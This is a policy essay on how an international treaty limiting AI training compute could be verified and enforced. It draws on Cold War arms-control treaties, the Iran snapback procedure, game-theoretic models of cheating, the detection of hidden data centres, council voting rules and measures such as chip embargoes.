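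A government with a complaint took it to the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet delegations met in private. In 1976 the Soviet Union was late in dismantling 41 old launchers. The Soviets admitted the delay before the United States raised it, and they promised to finish by June. They also agreed to an American demand that no more submarines with replacement missiles begin sea trials until then. They kept both promises. The United States shrank the shelters it had put over some of its silos during building work, after the Soviets complained that the shelters blocked the view.

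Keeping compliance disputes private made it easier to back down. Even the Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard the current and former American commissioners in closed session when it examined SALT compliance in 1979. Critics thought the arrangement was too forgiving. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* pointed out that the president made the final decision on whether to raise a suspected violation, and that deliberately ambiguous treaty language made it easy to dispute what counted as one.

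The best example of a violator backing down is the Soviet Union under the ABM Treaty. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking objects in space. The United States stayed in the treaty but announced in 1988 that it wouldn't conclude a new agreement on long-range weapons while the radar stood. The next year the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and his government agreed to tear the radar down. It did so only after six years, and under a new leadership that badly wanted the next agreement.

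An enforcement clause would have added little. Neither superpower would have let an outside body judge it, and each could already hurt the other by building more missiles or refusing the next treaty. Each side also had thousands of warheads, so a few dozen extra launchers didn't change the balance, and a government could argue about a violation for years before it had to respond. Adding a list of penalties would mainly have made the treaty harder to negotiate.

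The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) added inspections and detailed technical rules but still no penalties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) calls it perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on AI training. Its successor, New START, shows that a state can respond in kind without abandoning the main limit. In early 2023, the United States accused Russia of refusing inspections, and Russia suspended its participation. The United States then withheld data about its forces and stopped notifying Russia of their movements, but both governments said they would stay within the limits on warheads and launchers. The treaty expired in February 2026.

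If states suspected Ruritania, they could similarly stop reporting on their own chips while still observing the training ceiling. This wouldn't restart the race, but states would know less about each other's chips when they most needed that information.

### Eleven years of the INF dispute

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed more than 2,600 of them. Inspectors could at first make up to 20 short-notice visits a year, but inspections ended in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

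Russia probably began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018). The INF Treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 over long distances from a fixed launcher and over less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each kind of test looked permissible, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a banned range. Ruritania similarly split its secret training into stages that each stayed under the ceiling.

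American officials believed Russia had started the test flights in 2008, according to press reports summarised by the Arms Control Association. US intelligence took about six years to determine that Russia had broken the INF Treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014) suggests that analysts may have disagreed about the missile's range, or that the early flights may have stayed within the limit. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and made its accusation public in July 2014. Russia denied it, asked for more information about how the Americans knew, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty itself.

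The treaty's forum for complaints, the Special Verification Commission, met in November 2016 and December 2017 without settling anything. By then Russia had evidently begun to deploy the missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the Trump administration then began research on a comparable American missile, which the treaty permitted, and took economic measures against organisations that had helped develop the Russian one. Both would stop if Russia returned to compliance. The United States evidently used sanctions even though the treaty didn't mention them.

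On 4 December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and gave it 60 days to comply. Russia reportedly offered to display the disputed missile, but the United States insisted that Russia destroy it, because inspectors cannot determine a missile's range by looking at it. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

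Reciprocity freed the United States from a limit that Russia was ignoring. The slow diplomacy also kept the allies united, and NATO held Russia solely responsible for the treaty's end. But Russia kept the missile. American intelligence believed that Russia wanted to escape the treaty's limits and had hoped to keep the United States bound by them while it quietly built its own force. If so, Russia lost that advantage when the treaty collapsed, but the outcome was still one it could accept.

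NATO weakened the threat further in late June 2019, about five weeks before the treaty ended, by announcing that it wouldn't mirror Russia's actions and had no intention of deploying new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. It had a decent reason, since it didn't want an arms race. But a threat to respond in kind won't deter a government that knows its rivals don't want the weapons.

The United States could wait because the violation did limited harm. James Mattis, the incoming defence secretary, judged in 2017 that the missile would give Russia no "significant military advantage". A forbidden AI model might give its owner a much larger advantage. The United States also left the treaty partly because of China, which had never been a party and which President Trump complained was expanding its own intermediate-range forces. A training limit between the United States and China could break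 down in the same way if a third country began to catch up.

Both sides have since acted outside the old limits. The United States took a launcher for missiles of this range to the Philippines in 2024, and that November Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

### After detection, what?

In January 1961, when governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, the strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. He had set out the idea a year earlier at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960). He argued that the risk of detection won't deter a potential violator unless the violator fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He examined four consequences: world opinion's reaction, the injured country's political reaction, military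 measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the treaty, and measures that go beyond this.

Iklé didn't expect much from world opinion or from the injured government's political response. World opinion has a short memory, and the injured government may have long-term policies that it values more than responding to cheating that has already succeeded. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes Iklé's summary of how purely restorative measures look to the cheater: "heads you lose, tails we're even". The cheater gains if nobody notices and, if caught, is no worse off than it would have been without a treaty.

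Iklé concluded that the injured country had to be ready to do more than restore the balance. It would have to spend more on defence and accept a more dangerous competition, so that the cheater would expect to end up behind. The American response to Russia's 9M729 missile never went that far, since a new American missile would at best have matched it.

Opponents of arms control sometimes cite Iklé to show that treaties between enemies are hopeless. Roberts points out that Iklé meant the question seriously and described several responses. Iklé later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

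Roberts also finds that the problem changed as treaties gained more members. In a treaty between two rivals, each violation directly threatens the other party, but in a larger treaty most members may be in no danger. He notes, for example, that Middle Eastern parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations. An AI treaty would have a further difficulty, because a member without large data centres couldn't respond to a violation by starting restricted training runs of its own.

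### How long can cheating go unanswered?

The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, makes it possible to work out when the threat of collapse is enough. Suppose a government receives one of three payoffs each month:

- *c* if both sides comply;
- *d* if it cheats undetected;
- *p* after the agreement has collapsed.

The government benefits most from cheating and least from collapse, so *d* > *c* > *p*. The other side detects the cheating and abandons the agreement after *k* months. The government values a benefit next month at δ times the same benefit today, where δ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

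Permanent compliance is worth c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). Cheating brings *d* for *k* months and *p* from then on, which adds up to [d(1 − δ^k) + pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good as cheating if

δ^k ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

The top of the fraction is what the government gains each month by cheating, and the bottom is what it loses each month once its rival has responded.

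As an invented example, let c = 3, d = 5, p = 1 and δ = 0.95. The fraction is then 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.95^13 is about 0.51 and 0.95^14 about 0.49, cheating leaves a party worse off if it is detected within 13 months. If a sanction lowers p to −3, the fraction falls to 0.25 and the limit rises to 27 months. In Iklé's terms, a restorative response leaves the cheater at 1, while a punitive one pushes it below that.

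The limit also depends heavily on patience. With no sanction, it would be 68 months at δ = 0.99 and six months at δ = 0.90. A leader who expects to lose power next year may care little about a treaty collapsing the year after.

The relevant period lasts until the other side responds, which can be long after it first suspects a violation. The United States suspended the INF Treaty about eleven years after the first suspected test flights.

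Payoffs also differ with a government's position. A government that believes its own secret run could kill its citizens may value cheating less than compliance. The fraction is then negative, and the condition holds however slow detection is. This is the assurance game, in which verification is needed only to reassure each government that the other is complying. A government that expects to win the race has less to fear from the agreement's collapse. If it puts *p* at 2.5, its rival has to respond within four months. Reciprocity may therefore restrain China better than the United States while American companies lead, and may restrain the United States better if they fall behind.

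The threat to leave also has to be believable. By Barrett's test, a rival will carry out the threat only if it would be better off resuming its own large training runs than holding back alone. A government that thinks such runs are suicidal fails that test, and Ruritania may know that the government would not follow through.

For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that the cheater drops to *p* as soon as the treaty collapses, because a cheater that has trained a better model keeps it. If that head start lasts seven months, roughly Finke's figure for the American lead over China, and each month of it is worth as much as a month of undetected cheating, the other side has to respond within six months instead of 13.

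If the head start is lasting and makes *p* at least as large as *c*, the fraction is at least 1. No power of 0.95 reaches 1, so faster detection would help only if it caught the run before it produced the head start. Otherwise the other parties need a further penalty. For instance, if the head start raised *p* to 3.5, a sanction that took 4 a month from the cheater would lower *p* to −0.5 and give the other parties 19 months to respond.

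Detection also depends partly on luck. If inspectors had the same chance of catching the cheater every month, the original numbers would require that chance to be only a little over five per cent. But a secret run that took one month would then be about 95 per cent likely to finish unnoticed, so such a low chance deters only cheating whose benefits come slowly.

### How soon could anyone find a secret run?

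Verification can most easily replace a penalty when other parties can detect and respond to a violation within the breakout time, which is the time a violator needs to reach the forbidden capability after starting to cheat. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran applied this principle by setting limits under which Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb.

There is no agreed breakout time for AI. It depends mainly on whether the violator already has the chips and somewhere to run them. Finke's figures give a rough idea of the time needed if it has to build first. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt data centre would take 12 months. A violator with a working site needs only the time for the training run itself, which was 23 days for Ruritania. Controls on chip sales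 therefore lengthen the breakout time of members as well as depriving outsiders of chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find a facility that draws more than ten megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because its cooling equipment looks out of place on such a small building. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial property, and 100 H100s fit inside a shipping container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study that used open sources, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

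It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

The table combines their findings with the H100 speed assumed earlier. It compares the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP with the 10^27 ceiling in two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine.

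| Size of site (H100s or equivalent) | Chance of finding it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | High; difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | Fairly high unless deliberately hidden | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Much lower | 29 days | About 80 years |
| 100 | Very low | 9½ months | About 800 years |

A lower ceiling on training compute gives more protection against dangerous models but makes a secret violation much harder to catch. To pass 10^27 FLOP within a year, a violator would need about 80,000 H100s, and other governments would have a reasonable chance of finding them in time. To pass 10^24 FLOP, Ruritania needs 2,000 chips and two weeks, or 23 days with the extra training it chose to do.

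The search is also likely to get harder. As algorithms improve, the parties would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and violations would then fit into smaller buildings.

Investigators can look for the chips instead of the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

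That is a wide margin when the compute limit is low. One per cent of a million chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in three days if they were as fast as H100s. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI had located only 15 per cent of the total, though it was looking only for large facilities.

The difficulty is greatest when the treaty starts. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible to track new chips from the factory onwards. If that worked, hidden sites would have only chips made before the treaty, and these would gradually break down and become outdated. Violations would then be most dangerous early on, when the parties had the least experience of inspecting one another.

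Verification could be much quicker at declared sites. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers) argues that inspectors working alongside a data centre's staff could make it extremely difficult to train an unapproved model unnoticed.

The tools for such inspections are only partly ready. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

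1. security features built into the chips;
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
3. sensors that measure signals such as power use;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence.

Governments could use the last three methods with relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. The technical methods could probably be defeated until engineers develop them much further. Baker and colleagues also designed the whole system for thousands of chips running for several months, so it is poorly suited to Ruritania's 23-day run.

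The case for silence on sanctions is therefore strongest for an agreement between the United States and China that set a high ceiling and covered large, declared data centres. Each could watch the other's sites closely, and each would know that a violation might restart a race it feared. The case is much weaker for a low ceiling, because a small secret site could finish its run before anyone found it, and the violator would keep the model even if the agreement collapsed. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open how to respond to a violation, the question Iklé started with.

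### Notice and reputation

Finke considers an agreement between NATO's members and China that would limit the computation used for training. It would last five years at first, while a new organisation worked out when the parties could safely relax the limit. A party could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and starts to build a data centre. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead, so the notice period matches the fastest data centre construction so far. Four months would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

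Four months is a third of the notice the MIRI draft requires, but it would be enough for five runs like Ruritania's. This is less of a problem under Finke's ceiling, which would take longer to exceed because it is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier run. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

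An easy exit might reduce secret cheating, since a government that wanted to train larger models could leave openly, but it may not stop a government that wants the other parties to stay bound. Russia could have left the INF Treaty on six months' notice, which would have freed the United States as well. If American intelligence was right about Russia's aims, Russia cheated in secret to keep the United States bound by the treaty.

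Finke assumes that the parties can't halt each other's chips. Great powers would then lose little materially by violating an agreement and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke adds that reputation is especially valuable if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with one another, which is uncertain. A government that expected its model to make it rich and secure without partners might care little what other countries thought of it.

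In the repeated game, a damaged reputation lowers *p* just as a sanction does, but the damage depends on what other governments believe. Russia did not acknowledge that the 9M729 existed until the United States published its name in late 2017, four years after Washington first raised the matter in private. Russia then claimed that the missile couldn't fly far enough to break the treaty. The United States had recorded test flights, whereas a secret training run might leave only electricity bills, a few witnesses and a set of weights that Ruritania could say it had trained lawfully. Ruritania would lose its reputation only if the accusation came from somebody other governments trusted more than they trusted its main rival.

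## Who decides that a state has broken the agreement?

An accusation from a treaty body would carry more weight than one from Ruritania's main rival, but the body can make one only if its voting rules allow it. An enforcement clause depends on the same rules, because a state that can block the decision to apply a penalty won't face it, however harsh the penalty is. The United States faced this problem in 1946, when it proposed putting atomic energy under international control.

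### The Baruch Plan

Early in 1946, Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, led the work on an American plan. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines, run every plant that could make material for a bomb, and spread those plants among several countries. A government that wanted a bomb would have to seize the plants on its own soil, which everyone would notice, and would then need time to build the weapon, during which other countries could respond.

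The Acheson–Lilienthal report relied on this warning time and specified no penalty. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information, the report deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that the United States mistrusted the Soviet Union.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch accepted most of it but insisted on penalties. In a speech on 14 June 1946, he called for "immediate and certain" punishment of violations, which no state could veto in the Security Council. A simple majority would decide, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The United States would keep its own bombs until the system worked. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that Truman refused to give them up without guarantees that the Soviet Union couldn't build any.

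The Soviet Union wouldn't surrender its veto. It wanted states to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and work out controls later. It also had good reason to expect to lose votes. The League of Nations had expelled it in 1939 for attacking Finland. When the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan at the end of December 1946, ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then failed in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union opposed it (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

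Acheson blamed Baruch, writing in his memoirs that the punishment clause added nothing to the treaty and was almost certain to prevent the Soviet Union from accepting it. Historians have reason to doubt that the plan would have succeeded without the clause, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), argues that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Western leaders had been more open with him. The encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan* also describes a continuing debate over whether the United States ever seriously expected the plan to pass.

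The demand to give up the veto probably gave Stalin a convenient reason to refuse a plan he would have refused anyway. Removing the veto also wouldn't have protected the other countries much. A majority vote could have made punishing the Soviet Union lawful, but somebody would still have had to confront a great power. Warning time would have helped the other countries with or without the vote. An AI treaty with a low ceiling can't rely on warning time in the same way, because Ruritania needs only 23 days.

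### Who can block a decision?

| Body | What it takes to act against a violator | Who can block it alone? | Can the accused vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 9 of 15 votes, with no permanent member against | Any permanent member | Yes, on sanctions |
| OPCW Conference | Two-thirds of votes cast | Nobody | Yes |
| IAEA Board | Majority of votes cast | Nobody | Yes, if it has a seat |
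| World Trade Organization | Nothing; a ruling stands unless all members present reject it | Nobody | Yes, but it needs everyone else's agreement |
| MIRI draft's Executive Council | Agreement of the United States and China | Either | Yes, if it has a seat |

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, the parties to a dispute, including the accused state, must abstain when the Security Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement. The accused state may still vote on the more important decisions, those on sanctions or force, and can veto them if it is a permanent member.

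At the OPCW and the IAEA, an accused state can vote, but its single vote rarely changes the outcome. Majority rule allowed the OPCW to suspend Syria's rights and the IAEA to refer Iran to the Security Council, both over Russian and Chinese objections. Great powers may find majority rule easier to accept in these bodies because neither can order an embargo.

Under the WTO's reverse consensus rule, an independent panel's ruling takes legal effect unless every member present agrees to reject it. This practically never happens, because the winning member would have to agree too. The same rule applies to retaliation if the losing member fails to comply in time, and arbitrators settle any dispute over how much retaliation is justified.

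Members of the World Trade Organization must agree unanimously on the judges who hear appeals. The United States disliked several of the judges' rulings and blocked appointments until the Appellate Body could no longer hear cases. A government that loses a case can now stall the ruling by appealing. One state can therefore disable a treaty's penalties, even automatic ones, if the treaty lets it block the appointment of judges.

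### Snapback

Snapback applied a similar reversal to UN sanctions. China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States, which negotiated the 2015 deal with Iran, worried that a single permanent member could veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, as Just Security explains. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) therefore lifted the old sanctions on terms that made it easy to restore them. Together with the nuclear deal itself, it set out the following procedure:

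1. A participant that believes another has committed "significant non-performance" takes its complaint to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to settle it.
2. If that fails, the participant notifies the Security Council, and a 30-day clock starts.
3. The Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
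4. If the Council doesn't adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day. The complainant can prevent this by reporting before then that the problem has been solved.

A veto at the third step brings the sanctions back. France, for example, could have restored them by notifying the Council and vetoing the resolution, even if the other 14 members disagreed. The complainant only had to believe that there was a violation, and no independent body had to confirm it. Iran therefore had little protection against a bad-faith accusation.

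The United States was the first to try, in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued in a letter published by the United Nations (2020) that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving hadn't changed this. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), other Council members widely dismissed the attempt because the United States had left the deal.

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the agreement. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025, citing a stock of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit. They acted in time for the process to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October. On 19 September, four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay snapback by six months failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned at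 the end of 27 September. Nine votes are also the minimum needed to impose new sanctions in the usual way, but Russia or China could have vetoed those.

Russia and China argued that snapback was invalid. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) describes their objection that the Europeans had lost the right to use it by keeping some national sanctions and siding with the United States after it left the deal. They also accused the Europeans of skipping the dispute procedure. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," a Russian envoy told the Council, according to RFE/RL (2025).

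The argument that the Europeans had lost their rights is weaker than the one used against the United States in 2020, because the Europeans had never left the deal. The complaint about the dispute procedure is stronger. The Europeans started the procedure in January 2020 but then suspended it, and the deal calls for a complainant to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure. However, Resolution 2231 only "encourages" participants to use the procedure, and the notification alone starts the 30-day period.

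Russia also claims that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Whether it did depends on the same dispute, because under its terms the resolution does not expire if the old sanctions have already returned.

### Sanctions that some states don't recognise

The restored resolutions freeze Iranian assets, ban arms deals with Iran, restrict its missile programme and prohibit it from enriching uranium. The European Union and Turkey introduced their own measures within days. Russia and China treat the sanctions as void, and the United States accuses Iran's partners of defence cooperation that the sanctions forbid.

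Russia and China have also prevented the UN from checking who complies with its sanctions on Iran. In March 2026 they objected even to discussing the subject, but the Council went ahead by 11 votes to 2 because no member can veto a procedural decision. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* reports that the United States accused them at that meeting of blocking the committee that oversees the sanctions. By mid-September the Council still hadn't agreed on a chair, so the committee couldn't work. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the two countries had also rejected all eight experts proposed for a monitoring panel. On 17 September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that eleven members supported.

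Britain insists that the UN sanctions on Iran still bind every member state. But without a panel to monitor them, the UN has no independent account of how widely governments apply them. Western governments could set up a monitoring team outside the UN, as they did after Russia ended the panel on North Korea in 2024, according to Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

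Snapback kept Russia and China from vetoing the return of sanctions, but it couldn't make them implement the sanctions. It also failed to get inspectors back into the bombed sites. Iran had reached an agreement with the IAEA on renewed inspections less than three weeks before the sanctions returned, then moved to suspend it after they did, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

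An AI treaty could lift export controls on chips and provide for the controls to return automatically. It would need a timetable shorter than 65 days, which is nearly three times the length of Ruritania's training run. The countries that supply the chips would also have to cooperate. If those that accepted the procedure supplied most of the world's advanced chips, a few dissenters would do less damage to the controls than Russia and China have done to the sanctions on Iran.

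### Two accused states under the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues put the United States and China in charge of the MIRI draft's Executive Council because they think that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a small group can respond more quickly. Under the draft, "all proactive" Council decisions require consensus. The draft doesn't define "proactive", so a lawyer might argue that the word doesn't cover a ruling on a complaint. But according to MIRI's summary, the Council governs by unanimous consensus, and the draft requires consensus to approve a challenge inspection. The draft's articles on the Council, inspections and disputes don't exclude an accused member from voting.

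Suppose the United States accuses Ruritania. If China agrees, the two governments can approve an inspection and find a violation the same day. No other body in the table could easily act as fast. But if China wants Ruritania as an ally or a customer, it can refuse the inspection, and the other parties can't overrule it. The Council may invite some of them to its discussions, but they have no vote.

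Suppose China accuses the United States of secret training. The United States can block the inspection, the finding and any order to give up chips. Each Council member can also veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States could apparently stop that body from pausing a declared American training run. China would still have its own intelligence service, all the technical body's data and its inspectors at declared American sites. But it would have to respond on its own, as the superpowers did under their missile treaties. The draft therefore has an enforcement procedure for smaller countries but relies mainly on reciprocity between the United States and China.

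Excluding the accused from the vote wouldn't solve the problem while the Council has only two members. If the United States couldn't vote, China would be the only judge of its own complaint.

A deadlock would block the challenge inspection, which might have shown that the accusation was false, but parties could still impose their own sanctions or take Protective Actions without a finding. This is a serious flaw in a draft that tries to limit the use of force. The Council is supposed to review each Protective Action afterwards, but under the same consensus rule it couldn't find that the United States or China had misused one unless that country agreed.

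Consensus works much better when the draft forbids something until both countries approve it. For example, a declared training run above 10^22 FLOP can start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing, so a single refusal stops the run. But the same rule protects a violator with a secret site, because a single refusal also blocks an inspection there.

### Would great powers accept anything else?

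The main argument for consensus is that great powers won't join a body that can rule against them. The Soviet Union rejected such a body in 1946, a year after it and the United States had both insisted on a veto in the new UN. A ruling against a superpower could also do harm, because trying to enforce it might lead to war, and ignoring it would show that the treaty didn't bind the strongest countries.

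Great powers have sometimes accepted weaker protection. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the WTO and the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose Conference can suspend a member's rights by a two-thirds vote. But the convention's penalties are mild and the WTO's penalties affect only trade. Even so, the United States disabled the WTO's appeals court when it disliked the court's rulings. Great powers seem more willing to risk losing a vote when they could tolerate the result. Drafters could therefore make inspections easier to approve than severe sanctions.

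Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Convention's but replaced its voting rule with consensus. The Convention's rule didn't help in the Syrian case while parties were unwilling to request an inspection, but it does prevent a suspected violator from vetoing one.

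The United States and China could go further and allow each other a fixed number of inspections a year without a vote, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the INF Treaty. The MIRI draft's annual limit on challenge inspections would still protect both from harassment.

For findings against other countries, a larger council with a majority rule might make fewer mistakes as well as being harder to block. Suppose, as an invented example, that each member votes for a finding 70 per cent of the time if the accused is guilty and 30 per cent of the time if it is innocent. If the members judge independently, the chances of a finding are:

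| Voting rule | Accused is guilty | Accused is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 members | 49% | 9% |
| All of 15 members | 0.5% | Almost 0 |
| 10 of 15 members | 72% | 0.4% |
| 8 of 15 members | 95% | 5% |

The council of two lets more violators escape and condemns more innocent states than the two-thirds rule does. Adding members while still requiring consensus would make it almost impossible to find against a guilty state. This matters for the MIRI draft, which allows its Council to expand.

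Real governments don't judge independently, since allies tend to vote together. If the 15 members formed three blocs of five, any two blocs could reach either majority. The council would then have a 78 per cent chance of finding against a guilty state and a 22 per cent chance of finding against an innocent one. A larger council protects much less against false accusations if its members follow their allies.

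The United States and China might accept majority decisions about other countries if they kept a veto over sanctions against themselves. Smaller states could fairly call this a double standard. They have accepted a comparable one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they got concessions in return.

Some responses could take effect without a vote. For example, chip deliveries to Ruritania could stop if it failed to admit inspectors within 24 hours and resume once it let them in. Nobody would first have to decide whether Ruritania had trained a forbidden model. An innocent Ruritania could end the penalty quickly by opening the site, whereas Iran could not stop snapback without satisfying the governments that had started it. An automatic trigger is more dangerous when the penalty is severe or hard to reverse, because a mistaken accusation could do lasting damage.

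Someone still has to certify that Ruritania refused the inspectors or that its chips ran more computation than it declared. A technical body could publish these facts before the council votes on a response, which would extend Goldschmidt's separation of findings from punishment. Ruritania's allies could still block sanctions, but the evidence would already be public. The MIRI draft requires the technical body to give all its information to the United States and China but doesn't require it to do the same for other parties.

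The technical body also needs protection from the governments it investigates. Under the MIRI draft, the Council adopts the body's budget and appoints its Director-General for a four-year term. If both decisions require consensus, either country could respond to an unwelcome finding by withholding money or leaving the post vacant, much as Russia and China left the Iran panel without experts. To prevent this, the draft could let the Director-General stay in office until the Council agrees on a successor, and renew the previous year's budget until the Council agrees on a new one.

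## Which measures could stop a prohibited training run, and should force be one?

If the treaty's council found a violation on the tenth day of Ruritania's secret training run, the parties would have 13 days left to stop it. Most penalties governments normally impose take months or years to work, so they would come too late.

| Measure | Could it stop a 23-day run? | Whose cooperation does it need? | Main cost to those who impose it |
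|---|---|---|---|
| End sales of chips and chipmaking machines | No, because Ruritania already has its chips | A few suppliers and their governments | Lost sales, retaliation |
| End cloud access | Yes, if Ruritania rents its chips | The companies that rent them out | Lost customers, lawsuits |
| Ban imports | No | Ruritania's main customers | Higher prices, retaliation |
| Let chip licences expire | Yes, if the chips have working locks | Enough of the parties that hold the keys | Small, once the system exists |
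| Sabotage by cyberattack | Perhaps, with long preparation | Nobody's | Retaliation, loss of secret access |
| Military strike | Yes, if the site is known | Often countries with bases or airspace nearby | Possible war |

### Chips and the machines that make them

A handful of companies control the supply of advanced AI chips, so an embargo on them would need fewer countries to cooperate than an oil embargo does. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the fast memory the chips need, and that no company matches TSMC in packaging the memory and processor together. If Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States agreed,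 they could cut off almost any country's supply. China is the main exception because it is building its own supply chain.

The cut-off would not affect the 2,000 chips Ruritania already has. AI chips typically last a few years, so the country's computing power would shrink slowly. To strengthen the threat of a cut-off, the MIRI draft lets the Executive Council cap annual chip production, which would prevent a party from stockpiling chips before it left or cheated.

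Smuggling makes a cut-off less effective against a low compute threshold. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Ruritania's site needs less than two per cent of that. A single disloyal supplier can also seriously weaken a cut-off. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine still sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers.

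Governments that interfere with the chip trade can also face retaliation and large legal claims. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, on security grounds. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers ran short of basic chips, and the Netherlands suspended its order that November. Turner (2026), in *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution*, reports that the owner is now seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands in arbitration. An enforcement clause could protect an exporting government from some such claims, but it wouldn't stop the retaliation.

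### Cloud access and trade certificates

Ruritania could also rent the chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 700,000 chip-hours at the H100 speed assumed earlier. At $2 to $3 an hour, a common price in 2025, the run would cost roughly $1.4 million to $2.1 million, which a small company could afford.

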